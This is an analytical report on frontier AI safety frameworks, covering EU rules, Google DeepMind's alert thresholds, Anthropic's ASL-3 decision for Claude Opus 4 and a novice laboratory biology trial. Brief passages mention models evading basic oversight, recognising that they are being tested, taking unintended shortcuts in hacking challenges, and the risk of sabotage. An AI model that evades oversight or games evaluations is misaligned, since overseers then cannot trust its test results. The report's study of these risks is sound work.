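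Nothing requires companies to forecast well, which is the weak point of this approach. The Code doesn't define "soon", and a forecast as wide as three months to three years would be hard to prove wrong. Companies don't have to check their old forecasts against what happened, although they should widen their safety margins if their record is bad. Outsiders may be unable to check the forecasts either, since companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only when necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

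METR has published a template for a safety framework that draws mainly on the Code and includes a section for estimating when models will reach higher tiers. In the November 2025 version, METR added that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company can fill in every section and still not have enough protection.

#### Signatories and enforcement

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, among others, had signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission (2025) says companies can rely on the chapter to comply with the Act's obligations for the most advanced models. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal obligations and must show another way of meeting them.

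The obligations have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, require companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Depending on how strictly the AI Office reads words such as "appropriate" and "reasonably foreseeable", it could demand measured margins and calibrated forecasts under the present text, or accept a few paragraphs of explanation.

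### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, and a risk threshold by the amount and probability of harm considered too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an example of a risk threshold under which a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage.

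Other industries have had such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they concern the harm itself. Two abilities that look equally impressive in a test may differ greatly in how many people they could hurt. A risk threshold also lets a company change its safeguards as better ones appear, as long as the risk stays below the limit. But nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

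An invented calculation shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. If 50 people a year would seriously attempt one, the model may raise each person's chance of success by about

1/10,000 ÷ 50 = 2 in a million.

If only 5 people would try, the limit for each is 20 in a million. No trial with volunteers could detect either change, and nobody knows which number of attackers is closer. A trial might show that three times as many novices complete a laboratory procedure with the model's help, but using that result to estimate a change of a few chances in a million requires a long series of assumptions about the rest of the attack.

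Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the two kinds of threshold together. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, which the company mainly relies on to make decisions about models. The thresholds still depend on the number of attackers, but the company has to state its guess about that number openly and can revise it.

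The Code includes parts of this method. Companies have to define their tiers and estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be as loose as "moderate" or "critical". They also have to explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable, but the Code sets no common limit for that risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits because the public bears the risk. The EU has left the choice to each company, so two developers with identical test results could make opposite decisions about release and both comply.

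## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The EU's Code lets each company decide how wide a safety margin to keep. Google sets an alert threshold below each of its critical capability levels, and since 2025 it has published which Gemini models reached one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, describes the procedure.

### From a harm scenario to a response plan

Google derives its critical levels from scenarios of severe harm. Version 3.1 has one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, one for hacking, one for harmful manipulation and two for AI research. A model reaches the hacking level, for example, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

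Evaluators then run early-warning tests based on the same scenarios, and try to give the model the tools and computing time that a real user might give it. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions of the same model, it starts with general benchmarks and sometimes a lighter set of the early-warning tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version has improved enough to undermine the earlier argument that the risk was acceptable.

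An alert threshold should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google can also draw on expert opinion and other information, so the threshold doesn't have to be a test score.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist of security measures against theft of the weights and deployment measures such as filters, monitoring and account bans. If the model has reached a critical level for misuse, Google can release it only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. It has to support that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

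These rules have two notable exceptions. Google requires the deployment measures against misuse only for external releases, not for use by its own staff. It can also treat a release as more acceptable if a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because the release would then add little risk. That reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every company followed it, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

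### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* and promised to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. In version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google aimed to retest at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's main training run. Effective compute combines model size, the amount of data, computing power and improvements in algorithms into a single measure. Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger.

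Version 1.0 also defined the safety buffer. Google would design its early-warning tests so that a model passed them before it was within one retesting interval of the critical level. This left no time to respond, because a model that narrowly failed the tests could be almost at the critical level by the next round, before Google had started on the safeguards. A company can manage with a smaller buffer if it is willing to pause, and Google addressed the problem by promising to pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests, if safeguards weren't ready.

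Version 3.1 has neither the fixed testing schedule nor the promise to pause work, although it still makes further development conditional on adequate security for the weights. Google now tests at various points in development "as appropriate", and may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if rapid progress makes the buffer inadequate. The flexible schedule lets Google respond to sudden improvements, but outsiders have no deadline to hold it to.

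The critical levels have changed too. Under the definitions in place in August 2025, a model reached the hacking level if it made high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper, and the CBRN level if it substantially increased a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0, published that September, defined both levels in terms of additional expected harm at severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented this in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* as a way to single out the threats that need the strictest treatment. The new wording is closer to a risk threshold, which Koessler and colleagues consider more principled. But evaluators could at least try to estimate whether costs had fallen tenfold, whereas Version 3.0 gives no number for "severe scale".

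In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework added tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is "significant" but not severe. One is for CBRN weapons, and the other is for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to work out its circumstances and get around basic oversight. Tracked levels are easy to confuse with alert thresholds because both sit below critical levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that an alert threshold is only a sign that a model may be approaching a critical level, whereas a tracked level marks a lesser danger that needs its own safeguards. The commentary welcomes the tracked levels but criticises Google for not explaining how it separates significant harm from severe harm.

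Google defines the stealth level in almost the same words it used for a critical level in 2025, so an ability that once counted as critical is now only tracked. A tracked level requires a risk assessment but no safety case. However, Google had treated the old level as exploratory, and it now has an explicit rule for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which it lacked before.

### The hacking alerts

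Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for hacking, in 2025. Google tests this ability with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. Its main set covers four skills attackers need: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The hardest 12 challenges are at the level of an experienced professional. Google counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in any of many attempts.

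Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, followed in August 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges, 17 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones. In separate tests of autonomous hacking, it solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. Google decided Deep Think was still below the critical level because it struggled with the challenges most like real attacks. The company had already put safeguards in place and was testing more frequently.

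By November, Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of the 12 hard challenges, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It solved two of them using an unintended shortcut, but Google counted both because experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have succeeded without one. The report gives the earlier result for the Gemini 2.5 models as 6 out of 12, rather than Deep Think's 4. The later tests allowed up to 200 attempts at a challenge, compared with 50 for Deep Think, which may explain the difference.

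The hard challenges were now nearly saturated. Google had expected this and worked with an outside company on 13 new challenges, each simulating an entire multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro couldn't complete any of them, and Google took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

By the calculation the EPA uses for groups of animals, a score of 0 out of 13 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 25 per cent on challenges of this kind. Counting only complete attacks also hides progress, because a model that gets through four of five stages scores the same as one that fails at the first. An early-warning evaluation would be more useful if it gave credit for each stage completed.

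Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of company documents. Google kept its safeguards active.

### The biological alert

Deep Think was also the first Gemini model to reach the CBRN alert, mainly because of its general ability and an assessment by experts, rather than any single score. It did better than earlier Gemini models on all the multiple-choice tests Google reported, and often gave more detailed answers to open-ended questions. Google then asked 8 of its own experts and 7 outside experts to work through attack scenarios with the model and estimate how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with its help. The experts disagreed about the chances of success without the model, but they thought it gave substantial uplift over web searches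 at some stages of an attack.

Google also said it could not rule out that Deep Think had already reached the critical level. The alert was meant to come before that point, but the uncertainty in the assessment was at least as large as the buffer, so the first warning may have come with no lead time.

Google released Deep Think with extra safeguards, including measures to stop the model giving dangerous answers, monitoring with human review of suspicious use, and the closure of abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed the safety case before the launch, and security for the weights already met the standard for the critical level. Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached that level. The company had prepared the safeguards before it settled this question, so its precaution did not depend on the buffer.

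Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert thresholds for manipulation or AI research. In the manipulation study, 610 participants either talked to a model that was trying to persuade them or read flashcards with arguments on the same topic. The model changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but Google found no statistically significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

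### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covered the company's newest frontier model. In its executive summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical levels for hacking and for biological information, or the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards.

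This statement is weaker than the one about Deep Think, which Google thought might already be at a critical level. It is also ambiguous. An alert threshold is supposed to show that a model is approaching a critical level, so failing to rule out an approach could mean that Argon had reached the alert thresholds, or only that it might have. thezvi takes the finding to mean that Argon may have crossed key thresholds, and complains that he often could not tell what a score meant. He also notes that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it is being tested, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

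Google responded by releasing Argon in stages. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that a group of trusted cyber defenders got access first, to find and repair software flaws. Other customers would wait while Google strengthened its safeguards against hacking and CBRN misuse. The defenders and Google's own teams would receive a version without the restrictions on hacking. The staged release gives defenders a head start, but that version would be especially dangerous if malicious users got it, so the plan relies on careful vetting and good security.

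### How large a buffer has to be

Version 3.1 describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than critical levels. Whether a marginal difference is enough depends on how quickly models improve and how long the response takes. The framework has no formula for this, but a simple one can be derived. The numbers below are illustrative, and no laboratory uses them.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once its time horizon reaches 40 hours of skilled human work. The developer retests every 3 months and needs 3 months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert threshold in one test and crosses it the next day. The developer finds out 3 months later and finishes the safeguards 3 months after that, so the buffer has to cover 6 months of progress.

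If time horizons double every 4 months, 6 months is 1.5 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 2.8. The test may also understate what the model can do. To allow for a true time horizon twice the measured one, the developer multiplies the 2.8 by an error factor of 2. The alert threshold is then

40 ÷ (2 × 2^(6/4)) ≈ 7 hours.

More generally, if *T* is the critical level, *R* the time between tests, *S* the time needed for a response, *D* the doubling time and *E* the error factor,

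alert threshold = *T* ÷ (*E* × 2^((*R* + *S*)/*D*)).

With a doubling time of 89 days, 6 months is slightly more than two doublings, and the alert threshold falls to about 5 hours. Both doubling times are close to published estimates for real models.

An alert at 7 hours is far below a critical level of 40 hours. If the developer set the alert only 10 per cent below the critical level, at 36 hours, it would have less than three weeks' warning at the slower of the two rates, even if it tested every day and measured perfectly. The buffer in version 1.0, which covered only one retesting interval, would put the alert at about 24 hours.

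With a doubling time of 4 months, the alert threshold drops from 7 hours to about 3.5 if the response takes seven months, like Anthropic's for ASL-3, instead of three. A developer that wants fewer early alarms can test monthly instead of every three months, which raises the threshold from 7 hours to 10. Building the safeguards in advance would work slightly better, because with no response time to cover, the developer could test every three months and still set the alert at about 12 hours.

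This calculation assumes steady growth, so a sudden jump in ability between two tests could use up the whole buffer. It also assumes that a lesser ability gives warning of the dangerous one, which some researchers dispute. A more immediate problem for Google is that its tests have no common scale. Gemini models went from solving 6 hard hacking challenges to solving 11, but nobody knows how many months of progress separate 11 individual challenges from one complete attack. To estimate a doubling time, Google would need to give the same multi-stage challenges to several successive models. Its biological alert rests largely on expert judgement, which is even harder to convert into months.

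### When Google may move an alert threshold

Under version 3.1, the response plan may include updating an alert threshold if a model reaches it but Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still "distant" from the critical level. This probably means raising the threshold or basing it on a harder test.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached the hacking alert threshold, and an alert that every new model reaches can't be used to tell which one is close to being dangerous. The original challenges tested skills one at a time, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the hard ones but couldn't carry out a complete attack. Google would learn more from an alert based on the multi-stage challenges, as long as it set the threshold low enough, perhaps where a model completes most stages of an attack.

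The problem with the clause is that a model should be distant from the critical level when it sets off an alert, because otherwise the developer has no time to respond. In the illustration, the developer set the alert at a time horizon of 7 hours because that is far below 40 hours. Raising the threshold because the model is still far away would lose that lead time. The developer would have a sound reason to raise it if one of the quantities in the formula had changed, for example because progress had slowed or safeguards had become quicker to install, or if there were evidence that the test overestimates the danger. The framework doesn't require Google to give such a reason, and it doesn't define "distant".

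The biological alert shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a changed definition is a correction or an excuse. Deep Think reached the alert in August 2025, Google changed the definition of the critical level in September, and in November it announced that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert. Yet Gemini 3 Pro was stronger in some respects, and did notably better than Deep Think on the DNA-cloning part of LAB-Bench.

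Google DeepMind says its new method assesses the harm a model might add in the real world, while the old one mainly assessed capability. Some of the evidence supports its conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro did not improve significantly on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. Outside evaluators found that it might save time for people with technical training but gave people with less training minimal help and sometimes hindered them. However, Google reported no result for Gemini 3 Pro against the old alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the model rather than the new definition. Eleven months later, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level even under the new definition.

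The change probably made little difference to safety at the time because Google kept its biological safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro. It would have mattered much more if Google had used the new result to remove them.

Google could make changes to its alert thresholds easier to trust by testing at least one model against both the old and new thresholds and publishing the results. It could also let outside evaluators check its judgement that a model is far from the critical level. Version 3.1 provides for external experts only "as needed", and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for not specifying when it would involve them or what information they would receive. Whenever Google raises an alert threshold, it could publish an estimate of how many months away the critical level is. If a later model reached that level sooner than estimated, Google would have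 evidence that its buffer was too small.

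## Anthropic's early use of stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Like Google with Deep Think three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether the model had reached a critical level. It released the model with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them.

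### The rule for an uncertain result

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. Every earlier Anthropic model had been at ASL-2, the baseline, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds classifiers and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, this makes copying them out slow and gives Anthropic a better chance of noticing a theft.

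Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force at the time, a model could stay at ASL-2 only if Anthropic showed that the model was sufficiently far below every capability threshold. Otherwise, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", apply the ASL-3 safeguards, and test further to confirm that the model didn't need ASL-4.

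An inconclusive result therefore had the same consequence as a positive one. Like the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, the rule put the burden of proof on the company, although Anthropic also judged whether it had met that burden.

Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, which was enough to make the ASL-3 safeguards compulsory under its own policy. It described using them as erring on the side of caution, which the policy allowed, but this makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was. The voluntary part was preparing the safeguards before the results were in.

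### The warning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic had anticipated this when it released its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It had run two trials, one with employees and one with outsiders, in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of the model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the outsiders scored 24 per cent on average without the model and 50 per cent with it, while the employees scored 27 and 57 per cent. In both groups, the average score was about 2.1 times as high with the model.

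Nobody produced a convincing plan without a critical mistake. Anthropic had recorded in advance that an average score of 80 per cent in the group using the model would indicate ASL-3 abilities, and had calculated that the risk would stay acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8 times. Sonnet 3.7 was below both levels, so Anthropic released it under ASL-2. But the model scored 69.7 per cent on a long virology task. Anthropic would have ruled out ASL-3 abilities for a score below 50 per cent and confirmed them for a score above 80. The company saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

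After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before a model required them, and it expected they would need improvement once in use.

Three months passed between the two releases, less than half the time it took to build the safeguards. The warning still came early enough because Anthropic had been working on the safeguards since at least October 2024.

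### What the tests of Opus 4 found

Anthropic repeated the planning trial for Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it. Each group had 8 to 10 participants, hired through two outside firms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives average scores of 25 per cent for the group with only the internet, 42 per cent with Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent with Opus 4. Few developers had even this much evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies published that July, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

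The trial was one of several tests of whether the models could help novices. The table shows the main tests for which Anthropic had set a level.

| Test | Level set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for acquiring a weapon | Acceptable risk up to 2.8× uplift; significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Rule out below 50%; confirm above 80% | 83% | 55% |
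| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Rule out below 50%; confirm above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the 2.8 line. Anthropic nevertheless called it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. This was sensible, because the gap was much smaller than the uncertainty. If the control group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, the uplift would have been

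63 ÷ 22.5 = 2.8.

The system card reports a control score of 25 per cent, plus or minus 13 points. Even if the 13 points describe the spread between individuals, the average of about nine people is still uncertain by roughly 4 points (13 ÷ √9).

The upper line was less useful. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have produced only a fourfold uplift, and Opus 4 could not have reached the required fivefold. The system card gives an alternative, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but does not define it. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, Opus 4 could not have reached that either. If it means an average score of 80 per cent, like the level Anthropic recorded for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 was 17 points short.

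On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the threshold Anthropic had set for confirming ASL-3 abilities, but the company concluded only that the score increased its concern. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. However, every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes, and Opus 4 scored far below the threshold for the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered those scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

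The tests mattered more for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-2. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where the company's own scheme called for additional evaluation. Its planning trial used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the decision. The evidence for releasing Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 was better than it was for Opus 4, but it was not conclusive.

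Anthropic also had to rule out ASL-4, which concerned help for experts and state weapons programmes. It relied partly on questions about the creative engineering of harmless organisms, on which Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41. Opus 4's score rose to 0.81 if Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question, but Anthropic used the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. In a separate set of six computational tasks, all the models were clearly below the rule-out level on four. An outside expert spent two days with versions of Opus 4 without safeguards and found them about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

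### Whether Anthropic drew the lines in advance

The thresholds for the planning trial and the virology tasks had already appeared in the Sonnet 3.7 system card, so Anthropic didn't choose them to suit Opus 4. But the threshold for the virology questions with images changed, from consistent expert performance in every subfield for Sonnet 3.7 to the experts' average score for Opus 4. Deloitte also updated its marking scheme for the plans, which lowered Sonnet 3.7's uplift from about 2.1 times to 1.53, a drop of more than a quarter. Opus 4 was only a tenth below the threshold of 2.8, so the choice of marking scheme could have determined whether it reached the threshold.

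#### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic had promised more precision in its first policy, in September 2023. It aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at one sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the level of concern, and to retest after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model that narrowly missed the trigger would have two thirds of that compute at the next test, still a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern. The buffer in Google's first framework left no such margin. Anthropic also promised to pause training if the necessary safeguards weren't ready.

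In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It had also finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. A fixed buffer is only useful if someone can measure it, so admitting the problem was better than keeping the sixfold figure. But the standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4, "sufficiently far below", gives outsiders much less to check.

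#### The promise to define ASL-4

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to define the capabilities that required ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of them, before training a model beyond the point where it triggered the ASL-3 tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day Opus 4 was released, accused the company of breaking this promise.

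Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added, correctly, that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Since March 2025, the policy had included a threshold called CBRN-4, the ability to substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. Obsolete updated its article but pointed out that the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests. The policy also left the description of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update".

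Anthropic kept only part of its original promise. It had at least some ASL-4 tests, since it ran them on Opus 4, but the creative biology test had no clear level at which to raise an alarm, and the company did not treat it as strong evidence. Anthropic also warned that small gains from one model to the next could make it hard to notice that a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic had changed the promise through its own procedure, which requires the board's approval. It discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but not in the summary on the main web page. It replaced the promise with a commitment to re-examine its thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards. This gives the company a reason to look ahead, but it can do so after the new safeguards are in use.

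#### The yellow line

An earlier dispute concerned a test of whether models could copy themselves and survive without human help. Under the 2023 policy, a model was ASL-3 if it succeeded on 50 per cent of a list of tasks. In May 2024, an Anthropic evaluation report called the same level a "yellow line", a warning short of the threshold. One critic accused the company of ignoring its policy but withdrew the accusation that October, after deciding the policy was ambiguous.

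The text supports both readings. One passage defines an ASL-3 model by the 50 per cent score, and another says the tests should trigger slightly below the level of concern. No model had reached the score, so the ambiguity didn't affect any safeguards. If one had, Anthropic could have treated the result either as crossing the threshold or as a reason for more tests.

### The policy of 2026 and the levels CB-1 and CB-2

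Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's safety goals. It kept thresholds but also required the company to quantify the risk from all its deployed models in new Risk Reports. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's critique of the first policy, had recommended a similar measure, verifiable risk thresholds for each safety level.

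Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.1 of the policy, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought fit. Any company can do that without a policy, so outsiders can no longer rely on a threshold to stop development.

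One reason for the rewrite was that Anthropic's biology tests had reached the "zone of ambiguity", of which Opus 4 was an early case. It was also becoming hard to tell whether models had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling it out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, taking a precaution, as it had with Opus 4, without first deciding that the model had crossed a threshold.

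The new policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings on its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and that Anthropic had applied safeguards for CB-1. In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

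Anthropic had revised the CB-2 threshold two weeks earlier. The revision may well have been an improvement, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new wording affected the result. Google's 2025 change to its biological level created the same problem.

### Whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards

When Opus 4 was released, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use it to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. But Anthropic could still return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic later still called the decision precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help people with a basic scientific education.

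Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, but that finding doesn't settle the question because Mythos Preview is a later and much stronger model. The absence of a known attack with Opus 4 doesn't settle it either, since the safeguards were there to prevent one. Anthropic's attention then moved to the next level. The biological tests listed in a later Anthropic system card include an ASL-4 uplift trial in virology but not the planning trial in which Opus 4's result was so close to the threshold.

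The precaution was reasonable even if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add only moderate computing costs, and it at first aimed them only at biological weapons, so most users would rarely notice them. It would also need the safeguards for later models, so less would be lost by introducing them too early. OpenAI later faced a similar decision when it could not rule out that one of its models had reached a critical level of hacking ability.

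Better evidence about Opus 4 would have to come from a different kind of trial. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't know how uplift in its tests translated to the real world, and experts disagreed about how much a lack of practical laboratory skill held novices back. A written plan can be correct at every step and still be useless to someone who can't keep a cell culture alive. For this reason, independent researchers have put novices in a laboratory.

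## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do biology

One of those researchers, Luca Righetti, had argued in August 2024 that most tests for dangerous capabilities were too easy. Most could only rule danger out, so whenever a model passed one, evaluators had to look for a harder test while models kept improving.

He illustrated this with the biology tests of the time. Models scored as well as the top 1 per cent of entrants to the Biology Olympiad, but sceptics said the models might only be repeating facts anyone could look up. The UK's AI Safety Institute therefore used questions that a web search couldn't easily answer, and models did about as well as doctoral students who had an hour for each question. The next objection was that biologists also have to work out why an experiment has failed. Models were still much worse than researchers at that, so a developer could feel reassured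 for a while.

Righetti thought models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026, but that many decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify a costly response. The first part came true quickly. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as Righetti recalled in an essay for METR (2026).

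He proposed deciding first what result would convince a sceptic, then designing the test to match. He imagined a trial in which non-experts try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000 and about three months in a basic laboratory, and would have to find a method and buy the equipment. He left open whether drastic action would be justified if 5 per cent of them succeeded, or only if 50 per cent did.

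Such a test would give developers no time to prepare, because a model that got many novices through the whole process would already have the dangerous ability. Developers still need easier tests to know when to start preparing, and a hard one to check whether the easier tests predict that ability.

### From written questions to laboratory work

The quickest biology tests are multiple-choice questions, which show whether a model knows the facts. Troubleshooting questions, such as those in the Virology Capabilities Test, show whether it could advise an expert who can describe a problem precisely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments. These tasks are closer to real lab work, where images are ambiguous and observations conflict, but they still don't involve novices.

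Trials of written plans, like Anthropic's for Opus 4, measure what a novice and a model can work out together in a couple of days, but nobody has to carry out the plan. Only a laboratory trial tests whether novices can do the lab work themselves.

More realistic tests don't always cost more. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Evaluators can reuse a set of questions on every new model, but Righetti points out that models beat most sets within months, after which the questions lose much of their value.

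Time is a bigger difference. Developers can test a model on written questions in the days or weeks between the end of training and a release. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, because they had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants before lab work could begin.

### The trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind so far. Earlier trials were short or had ten participants or fewer. This one had 153, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety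 classifiers. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in.

The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. After a warm-up task of measuring small amounts of liquid, they had three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure a quantity of RNA. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

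The main measure, which the researchers had registered before the trial, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five people with only the internet (6.6 per cent) and four people with AI (5.2 per cent) did so. The table also gives the results for each task, taken from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

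| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
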